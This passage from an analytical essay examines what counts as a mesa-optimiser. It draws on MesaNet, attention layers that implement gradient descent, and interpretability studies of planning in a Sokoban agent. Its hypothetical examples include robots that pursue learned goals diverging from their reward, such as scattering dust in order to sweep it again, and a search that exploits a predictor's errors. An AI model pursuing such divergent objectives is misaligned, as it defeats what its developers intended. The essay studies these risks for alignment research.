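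The choice of base optimiser also affects what we can learn from comparing objectives. The delivery planner minimised distance while the programmer had selected for speed, which explained why the van sat in traffic. Comparing the planner's distances with the programmer's inclusive fitness would not explain this, because fitness played no part in choosing between the three programs. Fitness would become relevant if people inherited their route planners and those with better ones had more children over many generations. Natural selection would then act on route planners much as it acted on how spiders build webs.

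## Built-in and learned optimisation in neural networks

Neural networks are easier to examine than the searching that the researchers who devised A* did in their heads, because every parameter and every number that a network computes is available to read. Engineers can write an optimisation algorithm into a network's design, somebody can choose parameters by hand that carry it out, or training can produce it without anyone asking for it. Concerns about mesa-optimisers mostly involve optimisation that training produces, which is also the hardest kind to confirm.

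### Planners that engineers built in

Built-in optimisation is a hand-written optimisation step inside a system that gets its other parts from training. An example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go by having it play against itself. From these games, AlphaZero's neural network learned to take in a position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A hand-written procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to choose which continuations to examine next, and AlphaZero then plays the move that the search examined most often.

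In TreeQN, the tree search is part of the network. TreeQN estimates the long-run reward of each available action by predicting the situation that the action leads to, then the situations that the next actions lead to, and passing the resulting values back up the tree. It represents these situations as lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN "an optimizer by design", and add that one could imagine an ordinary network learning a similar algorithm.

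Universal Planning Networks, their other example, plan by gradient descent. Such a network starts with a provisional sequence of actions, predicts where it leads, and repeatedly adjusts the actions, not its own parameters, to bring the result closer to the goal. The designers wrote this optimisation procedure too. But Hubinger and colleagues knew of experiments in which networks had learned optimisation algorithms, so they thought training might one day produce an entire planner of this kind, including its optimisation steps.

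That was a conjecture in 2019. TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks show that a network can contain a search and still learn by gradient descent, but they are not evidence that gradient descent tends to produce a search.

### MesaNet's least-squares layer

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case of built-in optimisation, a language model that solves a small optimisation problem each time it reads a token. The model was designed as an alternative to the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer stores information about every earlier token and uses all of it to predict the next one, so each prediction takes more computation as the text gets longer. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size.

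In these designs, the memory is a table of numbers, Φ (phi), that converts "keys" into "values". Both are lists of numbers that the network computes from the text. A key works like a label and a value like the information filed under it. Each token adds a new pair, and most of the designs respond by correcting Φ slightly. MesaNet instead finds the Φ that fits all the pairs so far as well as possible, by minimising

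L(Φ) = ½ Σ ζᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the i-th pair, and Φkᵢ is the value that the memory returns for that key. The first term adds up the squared errors. The weight ζᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and can be smaller for older pairs, which lets the memory forget them. The second term penalises large numbers in Φ, and Λ controls the size of the penalty.

Suppose that keys and values were single numbers, that the text had supplied the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and that the layer forgot nothing. With a penalty of 0.1, the loss would be

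L(Φ) = ½[(2 − Φ)² + (4 − 2Φ)²] + ½ × 0.1 × Φ²

Its slope is zero where 5.1 × Φ = 10, so the best Φ is about 1.96. Given the key 3 at the next token, the layer would return about 5.88. The pairs are consistent with doubling, which would give 6, but the penalty lowers the answer slightly.

In the tested models, each key contains 128 numbers, so instead of one division the layer has to solve 128 equations with 128 unknowns. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which mathematicians published in the early 1950s. The method starts from a guess and improves it step by step, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic it would finish within 128 steps, but von Oswald and colleagues normally stopped it after 30.

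The researchers trained MesaNet models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens of text, and compared them with models that differed only in the Mesa layer. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The largest MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six collections of text. The best competing model with a fixed-size memory and no Mesa layer scored 13.87, and Mamba2, a better-known design, scored 14.58. MesaNet roughly matched a transformer on this average. It did better than the transformer at unscrambling words after seeing examples (10.1% against 7.0%), but worse at retrieving information from earlier in a text (41.8% against 52.3%).

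These gains are modest, and a layer that takes 30 solver steps needs roughly 30 times as many operations as the simplest alternatives. The solver still affects the predictions, which became worse, especially late in a text, when von Oswald and colleagues reduced the number of steps throughout the network. Stopping each calculation once its error was small enough took about nine steps on average and made the predictions almost no worse.

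MesaNet meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser because it searches for a solution and its memory holds the totals that define the objective. But people wrote the search and chose a sum of squared errors as the form of the objective. Training determined the keys and values, the rate of forgetting and the size of the penalty. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this to mesa-optimisation, observing that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

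The objectives also varied within a single model. Each layer has several heads, which are copies of the same mechanism with different parameters. In almost every layer, one or two heads had problems that became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while the other heads' problems stayed easy. MesaNet's code therefore shows that the model minimises squared errors, but not what any particular head has learned to store.

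### A gradient step in hand-set weights

A network can also carry out optimisation without a solver built into its design. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) how to choose the parameters of one attention layer so that it reproduces one step of gradient descent. They suggested that a layer that solved the whole problem might work better, and MesaNet later used this idea.

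Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. A standard transformer first applies a function called softmax to the weights, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax.

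The layer's input contains some example pairs (x, y) and a new x, and its task is to predict the matching y. The network's parameters stay fixed while it does this, and researchers call this ability in-context learning.

One can also solve the task by ordinary gradient descent, by fitting a model y = wx to the N example points. The loss and the change in w after one step are

L(w) = (1 ÷ 2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

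Δw = −(η ÷ N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

For the same points (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the model predicts 0 both times, so its errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its x gives −2 and −8, which add up to −10. The weight w therefore changes by −(0.1 ÷ 2) × (−10) = 0.5, so the new weight is 0.5 and the prediction for x = 3 is 1.5.

To get the same result from attention, von Oswald and colleagues choose parameters that make every key and query equal to x and every value equal to the starting model's error. The layer multiplies its sum by η ÷ N, which is 0.05 here. For the new point x = 3, the calculation is:

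| Example point | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × key × query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | −24 |

The last column adds up to −30, and 0.05 × (−30) = −1.5. The network's output stage reverses the sign, so the prediction is again 1.5. The two methods agree because they do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the errors times x to get a weight and then multiplies the weight by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 before adding up.

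The attention layer records its progress by changing the example points, without ever storing the weight 0.5. Their y-values fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 4 to 3, which are the errors that a model with a weight of 0.5 would leave. A second layer with the same parameters uses these errors to add 1.125 to the prediction, raising it to 2.625. A second step of ordinary gradient descent would raise the weight to 0.875 and give the same prediction. Further layers would bring the prediction closer to 6.

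This proves that attention layers can carry out gradient descent, but it involves no training, so it can't show that training ever produces such parameters. It is also doubtful whether a single layer searches, since it adds up two products and never tries an alternative. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that, with a starting weight of 0, the layer can be described as kernel smoothing, which predicts a new value by adding up the known ones, weighted by similarity. In the example, that sum is 0.05 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 1.5. They consider this description too limited for networks with several layers, where each layer improves on the result of the one before. That seems right, since repeated improvement is also why ordinary gradient descent is called a search.

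### How closely trained layers match

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained attention layers on the same kind of task to see what parameters they would learn. Each task had ten example points, generated by its own random linear rule with ten inputs and one output. Training used new tasks at every step, so the layers couldn't memorise the answers.

When the model had one linear attention layer, the trained version and the hand-set version made nearly the same predictions on 10,000 new tasks and responded in nearly the same way to changes in the input. Their parameters also matched, apart from a difference of scale that doesn't affect the output. When the researchers corrected the scale and averaged the two sets of parameters, the resulting layer performed just as well as either.

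The trained layer and the hand-set layer still matched in conditions that training had not covered. When the researchers used larger inputs than in training, both layers got worse in the same way. When they applied each layer 50 times in a row, with every update reduced to three quarters of its normal size, both lowered the loss at the same rate. These results are much better evidence that the layers run the same algorithm than similar predictions on familiar tasks, where two different algorithms could easily agree. They also mean that a trained layer and a hand-set layer can be practically identical despite their different histories, which matters for any definition of a mesa-optimiser that depends on who wrote the algorithm.

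The evidence is weaker for networks that resemble real transformers. With several layers, trained networks did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for differences in the curvature of the loss. For a five-layer network, they had to tune a step size and a correction for each layer, ten numbers in all. GD++ then predicted the network's behaviour very well, but averaging the parameters now reduced performance. Part of the agreement may therefore come from tuning those ten numbers.

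A single standard softmax layer could not match gradient descent with one head, though it could come close with two. When x and y were given as separate tokens, which is closer to how a language model receives text, a two-layer network performed only one step of gradient descent, because its first layer had to copy each y next to its x. Training also took about ten times as long.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer can implement an algorithm only with particular parameters, which training may not find. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, "not gradient descent". A second-order method uses both the slope and the rate at which the slope changes. In the example with two points,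 the slope at w = 0 is −5 and rises by 2.5 for each unit of w, so it reaches zero at w = 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2. A second-order method can jump there in one step.

This dispute barely weakens the claim that such transformers optimise internally, because second-order methods are also optimisation algorithms. But it shows that identifying an algorithm by comparing results is hard, since different methods can produce similar answers.

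It is much less certain that large language models work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues, who tested small transformers on simple regression problems, suggested that large models might, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Researchers soon disagreed about larger models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites one paper whose title includes the claim that language models "implicitly perform gradient descent as meta-optimizers", and another whose title is a question about whether pretrained transformers "really" learn in context by gradient descent. A language model's prompt rarely contains a clean numerical problem, so it isn't even obvious which loss researchers should look for.

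### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network that fits a line to some points solves a problem without acting on its surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about agents that plan their actions, and the most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

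The agent uses a design called DRC, which researchers introduced in 2019 and trained by model-free reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that nobody gave the agent a model of the game or a planning procedure. The agent still rivals MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero with a built-in tree search. DRC's designers made the network pass information through its three layers three times before each move. This repetition makes a search easier to learn, but the designers did not specify what the network should do with it.

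Good play doesn't prove that an agent is planning, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) looks for evidence that the agent forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

They began with probes, which are very simple models that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so the network had apparently already computed much of what the agent would do. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

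Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave it 15 more passes through the network, the routes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

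A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They altered the network's internal numbers so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. A trial succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with changes taken from random probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

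| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Same, random change | Route for a box | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were less effective in every case, though their results varied widely between random probes. The agent's internal plans therefore seem to guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from watching routes change in particular levels.

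### Plans without an obvious search

An agent can have a plan without comparing it with any others. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

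They found good evidence of plans in a DRC network they had trained themselves. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also tested interventions on difficult standard levels, where these worked less well than on Bush and colleagues' specially designed levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when success only required that the box could be redirected in some way that didn't obviously ruin the level. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time on average.

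When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better plan and followed it. This resembles the recovery from disturbance that Flint requires of an optimizing system. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The circling seems to give the network time to compute, because the agent's plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

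Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They could not find any number that represented the value of a plan, or any mechanism that compared two plans held at the same time. The levels where A* had to examine the most positions were also not the ones where extra thinking time helped most. The researchers acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

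### How the agent builds and selects a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found some of the missing pieces by examining the same network's parameters directly instead of relying on probes. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of these, called path channels, a high number on a square means the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

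The network starts a route by raising its activations next to boxes and targets. Small grids of parameters, applied at every square, then extend the route about a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The parameters that let a route turn are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. The network can then form another route, much as a hand-written search backtracks from a dead end.

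Sometimes two routes from the same box remain. In one level that the researchers built, a box could go down then right, or right then down, and both routes were equally good. The network represented both at first. The two directions then suppressed each other on the box's square until only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, so the network had been using those connections to eliminate one of the routes.

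Other experiments supported this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3%. Altering the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. After the researchers made the route-extending parameters 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

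Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that this network is an agentic mesa-optimiser, and therefore that such optimisers exist. In their view, earlier work on transformers that fit regression models hadn't established this, because fitting a regression isn't agentic behaviour. They regard the numbers in the path channels as something like a learned value function, which estimates how good each move is. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones, and the network tends to choose the route with the higher values.

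These values differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for each step. The path channels don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the first route to connect tends to suppress the other. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer route.

A process can count as a search for a short route even if it never compares route lengths. Breadth-first search, a standard hand-written algorithm, explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away and so on, so the first route to reach the target is a shortest one. The Sokoban network similarly develops several partial routes, abandons those that fail and selects one of the rest, which meets most of the definition that the 2024 study used.

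The network's mesa-objective is harder to identify. A hand-written breadth-first search includes a line that checks whether the target has been reached. The nearest equivalent in the network is the activity that spreads backwards from the targets, which suggests an objective such as "connect each box to a target". If that is right, the network represents the objective, but only across many channels and connections, and the preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast routes grow. The agent might therefore satisfy the 2019 definition but fail Barnett's stricter requirement that people be able to extract the objective easily.

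Most of the findings also come from one game, Sokoban, and one network design, the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting parameters. Their main network has only 1.29 million parameters, yet they could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels after inspecting them all by hand. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network that played Sokoban, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

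## Narrower definitions that leave hand-written optimisers out

Nobody wrote the method by which the Sokoban agent builds its routes, whereas people wrote every line of A*. One could keep A* out of the definition by making this difference part of it. That means denying premise 4 of the argument, which says that an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser if a base optimiser found it. Hubinger and colleagues do seem to draw such a line in places, though not always the same line. Their remarks, and their readers' questions, suggest four conditions that one could add:

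- Training, not a person, must have produced the optimisation algorithm.
- Training must have produced the objective, whoever wrote the algorithm.
- The optimisation must have arisen because it helped with some other task.
- The base optimiser must have selected the optimiser by output, while nobody specified its objective.

### A learned algorithm

The paper also appeared as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where its authors answered questions. One post suggests that training a system to predict people might turn it into an optimiser. People often optimise, so predicting them involves reasoning about optimisation, and the system could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. A reader objected that such a network would contain an optimiser rather than be one. One author replied that training would produce the whole system,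 including the optimisation, and added that systems with hard-coded optimisation "aren't mesa-optimizers".

The author's reason was that a network can use learned machinery for any purpose, including making predictions as well as choosing actions. AlphaZero's tree search can't be reused this way, because it runs only where the engineers put it and only chooses moves.

That distinguishes AlphaZero from a network that has learned to search, but it doesn't quite distinguish hand-written algorithms from learned ones. People wrote MesaNet's least-squares solver, but training determines which problems each part of the network gives it. So a hand-written optimiser can also serve purposes that its programmers didn't choose.

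The word "learned" is also a problem. If a programmer can be a base optimiser, A* counts as a learned algorithm in the glossary's sense, so requiring a mesa-optimiser to be learned does not exclude it. The requirement excludes hand-written algorithms only if "learned" means that an automatic process such as gradient descent settled the details.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose the delivery firm asks an AI coding assistant for a route planner and gets A* back. No person wrote this copy and no training run searched for it. The assistant most likely reproduced a published algorithm. In more ordinary cases, the condition excludes A*, SAT solvers and gradient descent and includes the Sokoban agent, as people would expect.

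### A learned objective

Other comments on the same post were about why the algorithm should matter. The post had suggested building a search into a system so that its network would have less need to learn one. A commenter asked how this could help if the danger came from the objective. The reply was that it might prevent mesa-optimisation, rather than improve the alignment of a mesa-optimiser. A follow-up question was whether the algorithm had to be learned, since a learned objective would seem to be enough.

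Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a practical difference rather than a yes or no, in a comment collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. If people write the search, and every part of the system learns what it is supposed to learn, they have more access to the objective. They could train it directly towards a goal they want, or force it into a particular form. If the network has learned the search as well, they first have to work out which of its parameters represent the objective. He added that writing the search by hand doesn't solve the problem completely, because the objective might still be badly wrong in new conditions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this made sense.

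In a footnote to the answer, Mikulik preferred to group one kind of learned optimiser with hard-coded optimisation. Nobody writes the update rule of such an optimiser, but its designers keep track of the objective it minimises. By "learned optimisation" he meant the kind that appears when engineers are not building the system around optimising or learning to optimise.

In a later exchange with Shah, Mikulik said he would happily drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimisers, but he wanted to keep the claim that their own goals generally differ from the reward. That is a reason to make the definition depend on the objective.

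If a mesa-optimiser is any optimiser with a learned objective, A* isn't one, because the programmer decided what it should minimise, and neither is gradient descent, because an engineer supplies the loss. But many everyday products would contain one. An online shop might use a network to estimate how likely a customer is to buy each product, then display the ten with the highest estimates. People wrote the ranking procedure and training produced the score, so the shop's website would contain a mesa-optimiser. One could accept this, since such a score can go wrong without anyone noticing, but the definition would then count a great many systems as mesa-optimisers in place of the ones it excludes.

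AlphaZero falls somewhere in between. Its designers wrote down what counts as a win, but its search usually stops long before the end of the game, so it mostly compares positions using the network's learned estimates of who will win.

### Optimisation as a by-product

Hubinger and colleagues set aside meta-optimisation, where the task itself is to optimise. If the definition of a mesa-optimiser also excluded these cases, an optimiser that somebody had asked for would not count as one.

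A learning rule that a machine discovered is a good test. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes one. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule by which an agent's experience changes its parameters. Here, a second neural network, the meta-network, provides much of that rule. It takes in a record of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for what the agent should do and predict. The agent then adjusts its parameters by gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The researchers gave some of the agent's predictions no fixed meaning, so the meta-network also determines what the agent learns to predict.

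The researchers let a population of agents learn from the meta-network's targets in many environments. They then used gradients to adjust the meta-network so that agents that learned from it would earn more reward. A rule they found this way on Atari games beat all existing rules on the standard Atari benchmark, including the one behind MuZero. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks they had not used to find it.

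Under the by-product condition, this rule is not a mesa-optimiser, because the researchers set out to find an optimiser. But nobody wrote the rule's targets, and the process favoured whatever led to high rewards in the training games. A rule that steered agents towards something that merely accompanied reward in those games could have scored just as well. The good results on unfamiliar benchmarks are evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. Still, Hubinger and colleagues worried about the same possibility in mesa-optimisers, and the by-product condition would put this case outside the theory's scope.

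The condition does capture one of the two dangers that the 2019 paper describes, that a system might optimise when nobody meant it to. Oh and colleagues knew they were producing an optimiser and tested it as one. The other danger, a wrong objective, exists whether or not anybody intended to produce an optimiser.

The condition also depends on how people describe the task. Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention layers to predict a number from some example points. The gradient descent inside the layers was a by-product if we call the task prediction, but if we call it fitting a line with the smallest squared error, the task was optimisation from the beginning. The delivery planner's task can also be described either way, so the condition can exclude a learning rule that emerged in training and may include A*.

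### An unspecified objective

One could also reserve "mesa-optimiser" for optimisers that a base optimiser selected based on their output and whose objective nobody specified. The paper's remark that programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly would then be a requirement for being a mesa-optimiser, rather than a description of mesa-optimisers.

The delivery planner fails this condition because the programmer had already written the goal of minimising distance into it before comparing programs by their results. The coding assistant's planner meets the condition if the programmer ran the tests, saw fast deliveries and never read the code. That seems right, because the code might be minimising distance without the programmer knowing. The rule that Oh and colleagues discovered also qualifies, since they selected it by the rewards that agents earned.

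However, an objective can be partly specified. MesaNet's designers chose a sum of squared errors, but training determined what the errors measured, based only on how well the model predicted text. The programmer might also read the assistant's code a week later, find that it counts minutes, and be satisfied. If the planner is then no longer a mesa-optimiser, its status has changed although the program has not. If it is still one because of how the programmer chose it, then a mesa-optimiser's objective can be completely known.

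### Written and learned parts

An optimiser's algorithm and its objective can each come from people or from training, which gives four combinations:

| | People wrote the objective | Training produced the objective |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the algorithm | Delivery planner with A* | A* with a network that predicts travel times |
| Training produced the algorithm | Learned optimiser whose user supplies the loss | Sokoban agent |

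When people write both parts, any mistake is in the code, where they can find it, as with the planner that counted kilometres. Such systems can still be dangerous. The paperclip maximiser, a stock example in AI safety, is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. It would be just as deadly if people built it from scratch, although, as one commenter replying to Mikulik pointed out, it would then involve no mesa-optimiser.

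If people write only the algorithm, the search can work perfectly and still aim at the wrong thing. Suppose the delivery firm replaces the planner's distances with predictions of travel time. The predictor has learned from trips in the villages, where vans always drive at 36 km/h and never queue. To keep the arithmetic simple, let its prediction in minutes be

T = a × d + b × q

where d is the distance in kilometres, q is the number of queues on the route, and a and b are parameters. Training sets a to 5/3, because a kilometre takes 1 minute 40 seconds at that speed. But q was 0 on every trip, so b had no effect on the error. The slope of the loss with respect to b is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves b wherever it started.

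In town, the high street route has seven queues and the ring road has none. If b started at 0, the predictor gives 16.7 minutes for the high street and 20 for the ring road, so A* chooses the high street, which really takes 40 minutes. If b started at 1, the predictor gives 23.7 minutes for the high street, so A* chooses the ring road. Both predictors were perfect in the villages, and chance determined which one the firm got.

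Learned optimisers are the reverse case. PyLO's *Background*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes training a small network on thousands of tasks to predict good parameter updates from the history of a training run. The user still chooses the loss. The obvious risk is that the learned algorithm works badly on tasks unlike those it trained on, so the loss stops falling or rises. Its updates on a new task could also consistently serve something other than the user's loss. The written objective would then be only what the user wanted, and the optimiser would belong in the right-hand column. Users can at least notice that something is wrong by watching the loss.

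With the Sokoban agent, either part can go wrong, and researchers have to find both before they can check them. Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to illustrate some of the ways a learned objective might fit the training data and fail later. One robot tries to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. This keeps the floor clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. They call this side-effect alignment, because the clean floor was a side effect of the robot pursuing its objective.

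Another robot wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and cleans because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment. It is particularly awkward for developers because correcting the robot's mistake would make it stop cleaning.

### Building in the search as a safety measure

If learned searches are hard to inspect, engineers might do better to write the search themselves and let training supply only the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this because a network gains less from learning its own search when the built-in part does more of the searching, and because people may be able to specify the objective or train it separately on data about the reward.

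The example of the button and the lamp shows how separate training can help. Selecting by output couldn't separate an optimiser that aimed at presses from one that aimed at light. Now suppose that engineers write the search and train a network only to predict when the reward will arrive. The agent presses the button at second 0, and the lamp lights at second 10. The last three columns show the predictions of networks that learned to associate the reward with different events.

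| Moment | Actual reward | Associates it with a press | Associates it with light | Associates it with a press ten seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0, button pressed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second 10, lamp lights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second 10, no bulb in the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

During training, the lamp always has a bulb. A network that expects the reward at the moment of the press is wrong at both second 0 and second 10, so training corrects it. This happens even though an agent that relied on the network's predictions would have pressed the button just as often. Hubinger and colleagues write that training rewards good predictions "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy".

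Training can't correct the network in the last column because it makes no mistakes until somebody removes the bulb. An agent that relied on it would then keep pressing a button that does nothing. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that a learned model of the base objective is still "underdetermined off-distribution", meaning that the training data fit several objectives that disagree in other situations. They conclude that a built-in search does not guarantee robust alignment by itself.

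A powerful search can also make the predictor's errors more harmful, because it favours options with high predicted values, including those the predictor overestimates. Suppose 10 plans are each actually worth 5, and the predictions contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted value of about 6.5 on average. If the search considers 1,000 such plans, that average rises to about 8.2, though the chosen plan is still worth only 5.

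A built-in search also doesn't rule out a learned one. Mikulik explicitly assumed that no mesa-optimisation was happening besides the hard-coded kind. If the reward depends on how people react, for example, the predictor has to predict people, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested might lead a network to optimise.

In its discussion of reward prediction, the paper calls the system with the hard-coded search a "mesa-optimizer". This contradicts the author's statement on the Alignment Forum that such systems are not mesa-optimisers. The paper's wording fits a definition that requires only a learned objective, while the forum reply fits one that requires a learned algorithm. The authors don't seem to have had a single narrower definition in mind, so their intentions can't settle the question.

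### Two networks with the same weights

All four conditions depend at least partly on how an optimiser came about, which leaves them open to an objection. Von Oswald and colleagues set the parameters of an attention layer by hand so that it performed a step of gradient descent, and a layer they trained matched it almost perfectly. Suppose someone hand-set a stack of such layers, with enough steps to count as a search, and a training run happened to end with exactly the same parameters. The two networks would give the same output for every input, and any tool for examining networks would give the same results on both. Yet the trained network would be a mesa-optimiser under most or all of the conditions, and the hand-set one under none.

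Somebody could also set the parameters of a more dangerous network by hand, such as a maze agent that plans routes to red things. It would walk past the blue door just as a trained agent with the same parameters would. A condition that separates the two agents therefore marks a difference in what people know about them, not in what they do. The person who set the parameters can explain what they are for, while perhaps nobody has worked out what the trained network is doing.

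Some of what Hubinger and colleagues say supports this objection. For them, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and a mesa-optimiser's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective. The twins have the same internal workings, so if one has an objective, the other has the same one, whatever we call it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar pair in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it didn't learn them in circumstances that would give them meaning.

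A condition about history is easier to accept for mesa-optimisers than for thoughts. Davidson's view implies that a creature with a working human brain can lack thoughts because of its history, which is hard to believe. Someone who applies such a condition to mesa-optimisers can still accept that the hand-set network searches and has an objective. They only decline to call it a mesa-optimiser, because that name refers partly to where a thing came from. Many ordinary words also include a condition about origin. As Davidson noted, skin is sunburnt only if the sun caused its condition.

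The name could still be useless, so a defender of these conditions has to explain why a network's history matters. One answer is that the history is evidence about the network's objective. Suppose that 1 in 10 networks from some training process has the wrong objective, compared with 1 in 1,000 networks that people set by hand, and that a test catches half of the bad networks and never rejects a good one. The probability that a network that passes still has the wrong objective is then 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, if it was trained, and about 0.05% if it was set by hand. Anyone deciding which networks to release should therefore ask how each one was made.

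That answer fails for the twin networks once somebody compares their parameters and finds that they match. Both networks must then be equally likely to have the wrong objective, and the notes of the person who set one network's parameters by hand describe the other equally well.

A better reply is that the conditions are about ways of producing optimisers. Developers train networks repeatedly, with new data and settings. A training run on mazes with green doors may produce an agent that seeks green things, whereas a person who sets parameters by hand will still aim for whatever they intended. The twins behave alike, but the next networks from the two sources may not. Similarly, two chemically identical pills can come from different factories, only one of which inspectors have approved. A patient has no reason to prefer either pill, but a regulator has to consider the pills each factory will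 make next.

I find no better use for a condition about history than this one, and it has a price.

According to this reply, the label "mesa-optimiser" does give some information about how a network came to exist and what its successors may be like, but it gives someone who already knows the network's parameters no further information about how that network will behave.

### The conditions applied to ten systems

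The verdicts below assume that programmers can be base optimisers. "Learned" means that training determined the feature in question, and "arguably" marks cases that depend on how one describes the task. The discovered learning rule is marked "partly" because people wrote the gradient step that moves an agent towards its targets. The travel-time predictor fails the last condition because its designers trained it directly on the quantity they wanted the planner to minimise.

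| System | Learned algorithm | Learned objective | By-product of another task | Selected by output, objective unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery planner with A* | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Gradient descent | No | No | No | No |
| A* with learned travel times | No | Yes | Arguably | No |
| MesaNet | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Learned optimiser with a supplied loss | Yes | No | No | No |
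| Learning rule of Oh and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A* from a coding assistant, code unread | Unclear | Unclear | Arguably | Yes |
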